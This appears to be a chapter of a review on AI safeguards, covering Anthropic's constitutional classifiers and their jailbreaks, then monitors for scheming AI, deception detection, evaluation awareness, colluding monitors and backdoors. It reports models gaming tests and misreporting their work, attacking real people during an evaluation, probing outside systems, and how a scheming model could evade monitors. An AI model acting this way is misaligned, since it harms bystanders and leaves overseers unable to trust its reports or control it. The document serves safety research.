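One family of detectors for language models has lasted much longer than the injection filters. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has paid outsiders to break the screening, published many of the results and rebuilt the system several times. Attackers have still found ways through, but most needed far more than a few dozen queries, and false alarms became rare enough for everyday use. This is the strongest evidence against concluding from the record that detectors always fail.

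### Training from written rules

A constitutional classifier is a language model retrained to recognise dangerous content. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what users may and may not obtain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of rules that allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

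The training examples are synthetic. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate these texts, reword them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text so the classifier does not learn to flag everything. When someone finds a gap, the developers can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

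The 2025 system had two classifiers. The first checked the request before Claude answered. The second estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, updating the estimate after every token Claude wrote. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. The test had ten questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew the system's general design, and most could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

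None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained more than five when the researchers required full detail. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and paid out $95,000. The software developer Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps, which a partial jailbreak does not give.

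The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that blocks this much is hard to get past even if it recognises attacks poorly, so the bounty results are weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist attack.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with better data, this time for chemical weapons only. In an automated test on jailbreaks that differed from the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. These much-quoted figures do not describe the system that withstood the bounty. Classifiers trained with the improved method on the bounty's broader rules refused about 1.74% of traffic. The automated attacks also could not adapt to the classifiers' responses, so the test behind the 4.4% figure was close to static.

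A week-long public challenge in February 2025 provided the adaptive test that had been missing. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

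Two conditions had favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated suspicious accounts.

### Internal probes and a second classifier

The first system judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This cut the rate of serious breaks by more than half but required 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation by putting a less demanding screen in front of the exchange classifier.

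In the final version, the cheap screen is a linear probe on Claude's activations, the kind of internal numbers that PIShield also uses. The probe's score at token t is

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where a(t) is the list of activations from all layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In one worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

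A single odd token should not end a conversation, so the system averages the score over recent tokens. The training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards "50% likely to be harmful", though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(z), using the averaged score. Training then concentrates on the tokens that look most harmful, so the opening can keep a low score.

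If the averaged score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. That many false alarms are acceptable because passing an exchange on does not mean refusing it. The probe and a separate classifier together also caught more recorded attacks than either did alone. They ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so each could catch some that the other missed.

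Anthropic sees another advantage in probes because a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The bounty could not test this fully because participants had no access to Claude's parameters. Attackers who had the image models' parameters defeated the detectors that read those models' inner layers.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with paid attackers. An attack counts as a serious break if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

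| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, for rewards of up to $35,000. The one serious break took 30 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

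The improvement in robustness is real but hard to measure with so few breaks. The last system had one serious break in 198,000 queries. At the third system's rate, it would have had 1.7 on average, so the difference is too small to show that the last system is stronger. There is stronger evidence that reading both sides of the conversation together helps. The three systems that do so had eight breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. This comparison is also approximate, because the protected models, the rewards and some of the questions changed between tests.

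Two of Anthropic's summary claims are more favourable than the paper's own data. The company describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but the original 0.38% was measured with different rules and traffic. The rebuilt first-generation system refused 0.073%, so the drop from that baseline is about a third. Anthropic also mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first generation, from the public challenge, while Cunningham and colleagues report four of the rebuilt version. Those four drew answers to every question with at least half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours' work. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

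### Outside tests and repairs

Anthropic let UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of the classifiers before deploying them on models such as Claude Opus 4. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI has broken every frontier system it has tested, but that the time it needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours on some models within six months. How well a model resisted attack had little to do with how capable it was, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards.

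In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack raised the average score on unseen biology questions, graded by the technical details in each answer, from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic additional prompting. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. A similar run against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost $210. The attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each request. Attackers had already used this kind of feedback to defeat stateful image detectors.

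Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. The institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Both companies have added countermeasures, and the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because judging single exchanges better may not be enough.

Later results support that advice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tried the same attack on three newer Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got past the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance. Earlier jailbreaks had reduced performance far more. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The newer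 test scored each exchange separately, so its results don't reflect the effect of bans or monitoring across requests.

The most public repair came in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model's classifiers also cover cyberattacks, and flagged requests go to a weaker model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI jailbroke single exchanges with the model within hours and longer agent tasks within days. Amazon researchers then reported a bypass that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users until 1 July.

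Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier blocks the reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a revised attack. The severity of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, while CNAS, writing before the model returned, considered the question unresolved.

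False alarms can be reduced again. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic has also reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. However, outside evidence has become less regular. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute.

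### The cost of an attack as a measure

If every version of a defence can be broken, how hard it is to break is a better measure of the defence than whether a break exists. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A technique can score zero on the last if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

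An attack can be much harder to find than to use. UK AISI spent months developing one that costs $330 to run. The difficulty of finding it protects a defender only while nobody else has the method. After that, protection depends more on the $330 and whatever bans and other countermeasures add to it.

What hours of testing show about a system's robustness also depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants spent 1,736 hours on one system without finding a universal jailbreak, whereas UK AISI's specialists needed only hours to find their first jailbreak of Fable 5. The systems and goals differed, so these figures don't show how much faster experts are than amateurs. But even when bounty participants have spent many hours without success, a specialist with better tools may succeed in fewer.

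### Why the defence lasted, and what a monitor could share

Weapons instructions are a narrow target for a classifier. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took UK AISI about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Cybersecurity requests are harder to screen because defenders and attackers do much of the same work, and Anthropic deliberately blocked many that were probably harmless. A monitor of an AI agent could also have a narrow target when it looks for acts with few legitimate uses, such as copying a model's parameters to an outside server. Looking for a security hole hidden in useful code is more like screening cybersecurity requests.

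Screening the output helps because the dangerous information has to reach the attacker, however cleverly the request is worded. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty's queries, 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. A monitor that reads an agent's actions has a similar advantage, since the agent must act to do harm. But a harmful action may look like ordinary work even to a knowledgeable reader, whereas a detailed weapons recipe seldom looks harmless unless it is disguised.

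The attacker also needs a long series of correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers and couldn't retry would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real attackers can retry, and a universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty. A monitor similarly has more chances to catch a harmful plan that takes many visible steps, but an agent that can do its damage with one command has to evade the monitor only once.

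Account bans make long searches for an attack difficult. UK AISI expects that a normal account would probably have been banned for repeated flags, though people can open new accounts. The operator of an agent has more control, because it can halt the agent at the first alarm and the agent cannot sign up again. This only works if the operator acts on alarms, and stopping work for every false alarm may be expensive.

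Retraining after each break is the classifiers' hardest advantage to reproduce in a monitor. Anthropic could repair its classifiers because bounty hunters, government testers and Amazon's researchers told the company what they had found. An AI system that got a harmful action past its monitor would have good reason not to report it, and the operator might never learn that the monitor needed repair. Developers therefore have to produce the breaks themselves by having people or other models play the schemer, and the repairs will cover only the attacks those stand-ins try.

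## Monitors of scheming AI, trusted and untrusted

A scheming model is in a weaker position than the researchers who broke image detectors, because it has to act on a live system, usually without practice, and one alarm may end its chances. Some of the defender's advantages disappear if developers train the model against its monitor. A monitor that might itself scheme also poses a danger that image detectors did not.

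### The image attacker and the scheming model

| | Attacker on an image detector | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the detector | Usually complete, including the parameters | Perhaps the general design, seldom the parameters |
| Gradients | Yes | No |
| Number of tries | Thousands of steps, repeated at will | Few, perhaps one |
| Feedback | Exact scores after every step | Little or none |
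| Goal | A wrong label, reached by a tiny change | Real harm, caused while doing an assigned task |
| Cost of a failed try | A little computing time | Investigation, retraining or shutdown |

A scheming model could know a lot about its monitor. Language models learn from text that includes published research on monitoring, and they can infer from a task that someone is watching. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December 2026 findings, mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

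Researchers at Google DeepMind have built tests for this kind of knowledge. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* measures whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and use them, and whether it can reason about how to get around oversight. A model that fails very likely couldn't scheme successfully, so a developer can cite the failure as evidence of safety. Passing shows that a model has these abilities, though it may not be inclined to use them.

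The protection a monitor gives depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a monitor misses a random 1% of hostile actions. An attacker who can try 500 times without penalty has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. A model that the operator stops at the first alarm has a 1% chance on its first try and will probably never get a second. A detection rate that would be worthless against a persistent attacker can therefore be valuable when the operator stops the model at the first alarm. If a developer runs thousands of copies of the model and each tries once, about 1% will succeed and the rest will set off alarms. The damage then depends on how fast the operator investigates an alarm and stops all the copies.

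Monitors rarely show the agent a score, but the agent still gets feedback whenever the system blocks an action and lets the agent continue. Attackers defeated stateful image detectors using only this kind of feedback. To avoid giving it, the operator can halt the agent or review its work later without telling it, though a later review can't prevent the harm.

The attackers' goals also differ. An image attacker can choose among an enormous number of tiny changes because none of them affects what the picture shows. An agent can write whatever it likes, but its output must both do the assigned job well enough to avoid complaints and cause the harm. Rewording a comment in a program doesn't change what the program does. These two requirements remove much of the freedom that image attackers exploited with gradient descent, although the agent can still choose which harm to attempt and when.

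### Does the record carry over?

The simplest reason to expect monitors to fail is that they are neural networks. Researchers have fooled nearly every neural network they have seriously attacked, and using a language model as a monitor gives it no special protection. The monitor may also be weaker than the model it watches. The proofs about weak filters concern specially constructed models, but a stronger model might still predict what its monitor will miss.

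This argument shows that blind spots exist, but an attacker still has to find them. In 2017, the detector with an extra class caught nearly all attacks on images of digits when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker targeted it. The targeted attacks succeeded by searching, using gradients and repeated attempts. A scheming model that has neither is more like the attacker who ignores the detector, except that it can think about the detector before it acts.

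The main uncertainty is how far a scheming model can replace search with reasoning. Attacks on image detectors don't settle this, because they relied on gradient descent, which doesn't reason about its target. Prompt injection is a closer comparison, since human contestants got past filters they knew nothing about, but they could watch the result and try again. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) developed its test attacks only against stand-in monitors, and some still got past the monitor it then tested. So attacks can work without any contact with the target, but developing these ones took a lot of practice on the stand-ins, which a scheming model might not get.

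Designers of image detectors also had to move first, publishing a detector that attackers then studied. An agent's operator, by contrast, has the agent's parameters, can run thousands of copies on invented tasks before giving it real work, and can later change the monitor without announcing it. This is a great advantage if the agent behaves in tests as it would in real use.

The 0% detection rates from image research therefore poorly predict how well a monitor will catch an AI that gets only one try. The lesson about static tests carries over much better because it doesn't depend on gradients. A monitor's high score on attacks designed without it in mind is weak evidence that it will catch attacks designed to evade it, however the attacker finds them.

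### Training a model against its monitor

A scheming model is limited to few tries and no gradients against its monitor only during deployment. If the developer uses the monitor's score as part of the reward, training can in effect give the model many tries and gradients to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. A developer who wants to discourage misbehaviour might set the reward for an attempt y to

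R(y) = task score − λ · monitor score

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A basic form of the method then changes the model's weights in the direction

average of ( R(y) − average reward ) · ∇ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. The gradient in this formula belongs to the model in training. The monitor contributes only a number, so it makes no difference whether anybody can compute the monitor's own gradient. The model gets a vast number of tries with feedback on each, and a failure costs it only some reward. Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of learning to defeat Data Sentinel on purpose. Here the developer would be running the attack by accident.

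Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 8 points, cheating earns 10, and the monitor subtracts 5 when it detects cheating. Detected cheating then earns 5, less than honest work, so training at first makes the model more honest. But undetected cheating earns the full 10. If the model ever happens to try it, training will reinforce it, because the reward doesn't distinguish between a model that has stopped cheating and one whose cheating is no longer detected.

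*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment of this kind by Farquhar and colleagues (2025). One copy of a model summarised loan applications, and a second copy read the summaries and made the decisions. Farquhar's team had biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned a higher reward, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries. After training, the first copy described applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. The second copy could use this signal, and the monitor didn't catch it.

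Smith and colleagues expect that the model had acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities, with no plan to conceal anything. The monitor still failed. Optimisation pressure can thus break a monitor even if the model has no hostile aim, just as gradient descent, which has no aims, broke image detectors.

A developer who tries ten training recipes and keeps the version that sets off the fewest alarms is also selecting for low monitor scores, though far more weakly than reinforcement learning does. OpenAI says it aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The words "strong" and "directly" still allow indirect effects, such as training on final answers that also shapes the reasoning.

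Avoiding this pressure means giving up the obvious remedy when a monitor catches a model misbehaving, which is to train the behaviour away. A developer who does this repeatedly may end up with a monitor that no longer flags anything and no way to tell whether the model improved. A monitor that has played no part in training or selection gives better evidence, as long as the developer does not use it for the next repair.

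### How well monitors score

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* shows how black-box monitors are built and what their scores measure. These monitors read an agent's text and actions but not its internal states. The researchers collected records of AI agents working in ControlArena, a set of simulated environments from UK AISI. They had told some of the agents to secretly carry out a sabotage task, such as downloading malware or planting a flaw in a program, and had given the others only ordinary work.

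"Training" here meant choosing a prompt and a model, without changing any model's weights. The researchers wrote nine prompts, combined the best parts of the top three into a tenth, and tried these four on three language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the combined prompt did best. It rated each record from 1 to 10 and reached an area under the ROC curve of 99.3% on the data the researchers had used to choose it.

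They then tested this monitor on coding tasks in which agents had cheated, for example by inventing test results, and the area fell to 93.9%. The area equals the chance that a random hostile record gets a higher score than a random honest one. Although the new score still looks high, the monitor ranked about 6% of pairs wrongly, nearly nine times the earlier 0.7%. Still, the monitor had been chosen for recognising sabotage, and it did well on a different kind of misbehaviour.

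The test was close to static because the saboteurs, though instructed to avoid notice, got no information about the monitor and only one try. To make agents cheat on the coding tasks, the researchers mostly asked them to demonstrate cheating for safety research or told them that code review was switched off. Neither prompt gives an agent much reason to hide what it does.

Wrong labels may also inflate the monitor's measured accuracy. An agent with sabotage instructions sometimes refused them, and an agent with honest instructions sometimes cheated anyway, so the researchers used language models to find wrong labels. These models probably share blind spots with the monitor, which would leave the hardest cases mislabelled. In the researchers' own example, 4% of the labels are wrong and the monitor agrees with the corrected label in 60% of those cases, which would shift its measured accuracy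 by at most about 0.8 percentage points. The new test data could introduce a larger error, because the researchers left out records whose labels looked wrong instead of correcting them, and these may have been the difficult ones.

Half of the records in each set were hostile, a far larger share than in real traffic. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hostile records and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If half of all records are hostile, about 99% of its alarms are real. If 100 records in a million are hostile, it raises 80 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% are real. The area under the curve is the same in both cases. The researchers acknowledged that developers need low false positive rates, and planned to report the share of hostile records the monitor catches at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

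*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, reading a model's chain of thought is more useful to a monitor than seeing only its actions. OpenAI's account of the same study, *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, adds that monitors limited to actions and outputs do far worse, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor through their chains of thought, though not perfectly, and the researchers warn that other training methods could change that.

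In May 2026, AISI drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitors depend on were already weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing down its working gives a monitor less to read. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond problems that would take about 6. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

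Developers use several layers of monitoring rather than a single score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes five: probes on the monitored model's activations, a language model that reviews that model's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are the most realistic of these materials, but they leave out anything that nobody noticed.

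### The shortage of confirmed deception

Researchers who study image detectors can make as many genuine attacks as they need by altering pictures and checking whether the classifier mislabels them. Nobody has a comparable supply of scheming examples. Smith and colleagues define a deception detector as a method for recognising when an AI system is trying to create a false belief to get something done, and they argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test one.

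Planned deception is hard to tell from a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a plan, or may have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers have trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the user has a certain name, and such a model is more like the stick insect than a schemer. A detector that recognises it may be useless against a model that reasons about what its overseers believe.

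Role-play creates a second difficulty. Models trained to be honest seldom deceive without encouragement, so researchers put them in fictional scenarios. In one widely used test, MASK, a model plays a secret agent who guards a secure site, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its posture and racing pulse, as a novelist would, which suggests that it was playing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

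Smith and colleagues tested how convincing such stories are by asking several Google models whether each prompt was likely to occur in real use, with prompts from real software for comparison. All the models except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. The question may have made the model more suspicious, so these answers don't prove that it had doubts while playing the part.

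A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so under most questioning. But after a MASK story, a single request to stop role-playing nearly always got it to give its real identity. If the model has in effect accepted that it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is wrong but honest, and a researcher who labels it a lie is training the detector on mislabeled data.

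The paper discusses five workarounds for these difficulties. All help somewhat, but none produces a set of examples that researchers can label with confidence.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look for any statement that the model believes to be false | Examples are easier to produce | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Label examples by the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
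| Train a model to deceive or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers know what they tried to teach | The model may learn a reflex, or not accept the belief |
| Study incidents in real use | Actions are better evidence than conversation | Many explanations fit, and present models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can check it without the missing examples |

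For a probe to recognise deception in new situations, deceptive acts must also have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored answers, some of them deceptive. Nothing inside the table distinguishes the deceptive answers from the honest ones. Real language models are not built like that, but the example shows that a model's deceptive acts need not share an internal trace.

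This criticism applies most strongly to detectors of intent. A monitor of actions often doesn't need to identify intent, because it only needs to recognise that an agent is, for example, running malware. In some of the ControlArena tasks, the researchers could check directly whether the agent had completed the sabotage. Smith and colleagues themselves regard detecting specific bad behaviour in current models as a useful and more tractable goal. A monitor of actions still can't assess acts that are harmful only because of their purpose, such as deliberately weak research.

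Real incidents provide a few examples. UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its tests of cyber capabilities and estimated the monitor's miss rate on cases that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case, a model given a task that a configuration error had made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. Any competent monitor should flag that, but the cases identified by hand can't show how many subtler ones both the people and the monitor missed.

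### Models that suspect a test

The operator's best advantage over a scheming model is being able to test it before use, but testing is less useful if the model can tell tests from real work. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests. OpenAI found in its tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

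The 96% measures how often the question came up, not how often the model concluded that it was in a test or acted on that conclusion. There is also no comparison rate from real tasks. If the model raised the question in 96% of those too, raising it would not help it behave well only in tests. The suspicion is dangerous to the extent that it is more common or stronger in tests than in real tasks.

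Anthropic has measured something closer to an effect on behaviour. In its automated audits, an investigator with access to the model's internal states looks for signs that awareness of a test influenced a real choice. A judge found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the blogger cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

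A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On this task, a test that included the line would have understated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it by a factor of about five. The work took a couple of days and covers only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

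The same blogger nearly threw out correct alarms. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most tasks that the few runs the grader flagged looked like grader errors, and the model's own account of its work supported that impression. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the grader was right. People who check a monitor's alarms by reading what the agent wrote can make the same mistake and count correct alarms as false positives.

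Models from more than one company suspect that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly,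 it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

This complicates monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. When the model writes "These people are simulated", that may be an honest belief, a careless assumption or an excuse, and the harm is the same in each case. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought it was in a simulation. The advice also applies to monitors, since a monitor that accepts the claim will miss the cases where it is false.

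### Monitors that might scheme

So far we have assumed that the monitor tries its best to catch scheming. An operator who uses one frontier model to watch another gets a capable monitor, but can't assume it will try. If the monitor shares the agent's aims, the agent can get past it without having to fool it.

Two copies of a model may not cooperate even if they share an aim. They have the same weights but different tasks and information, and a monitor that approves a hostile action risks exposing itself. If each copy cared only about its own success, the monitor might do better by reporting the agent. The operator can't count on this, because nobody yet has a reliable way to determine a model's aims.

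Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness offer one way to decide which monitors to trust. A monitor that fails them is probably unable to scheme. But a model that can't reason about how to get around oversight may also have trouble recognising such reasoning in another model, so failing the tests is some evidence that a monitor will miss clever attacks.

An operator can also check an untrusted monitor by mixing known harmful actions into the stream it reads. If the monitor deliberately passes 10% of harmful actions and can't tell the planted ones from the real ones, the operator has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one miss in 50 planted actions. A monitor that can tell them apart will get a perfect record by flagging every planted action, while still passing real ones. The check therefore depends on how closely the planted actions resemble real ones, and a monitor's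 suspicion that it is being tested weakens the check just as an agent's suspicion weakens tests of agents.

Developers have also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and support the systems for evaluating those same models, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS. A misaligned model in that role could sabotage the tools meant to expose it. IAPS presents this as a risk and doesn't report that it has happened.

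### Correlated errors

Even an untrusted monitor with no hostile aims may fail if it makes the same mistakes as the model it watches. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. They started from an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

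k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). For example, if two reviewers each judge 90% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of cases, and both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 94%, k is 0.67 and they are both wrong on 7%. The second reviewer then catches three in ten of the first one's mistakes, instead of the nine in ten an independent reviewer would catch.

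Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities as well as their final choices. They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Better models tend to resemble good judges more, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge.

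In one example, a large Qwen model acting as a judge overrated two models and ranked them in the wrong order. It judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly and a larger Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Much of it could have a simpler explanation, which is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs and so will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Similarly, a monitor that resembles the agent may miss a harmful flaw that the agent could easily overlook in its own work. An agent trying to hide something could start from what looks harmless to itself. Attacks transferred between image detectors for a similar reason.

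Choosing a monitor from another developer may help less than hoped. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

These results support concern about correlated mistakes but are not evidence about shared aims. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, a different task from reviewing an agent's work for sabotage. The models are from around 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The study also shows only correlation. To establish that similarity causes lenient judging, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues consider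 that an open problem.

One part of the study gives some support for using weaker, trusted monitors. In 12 pairings of a small model with a larger one, over 15 language tasks, the researchers trained the larger model as well as they could on correct answers. It still got about 14% of all the questions wrong, and the small model got about a fifth of those right. A weak monitor may notice some things that a strong one misses, so this is a reason to use both. The comparison of 130 models doesn't show how much the errors of weak and strong models overlap, because it compared each model with others of similar accuracy.

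### Undetectable backdoors

The worst kind of untrusted monitor works perfectly except when it receives a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can build such a model and that testing cannot expose it. Their example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

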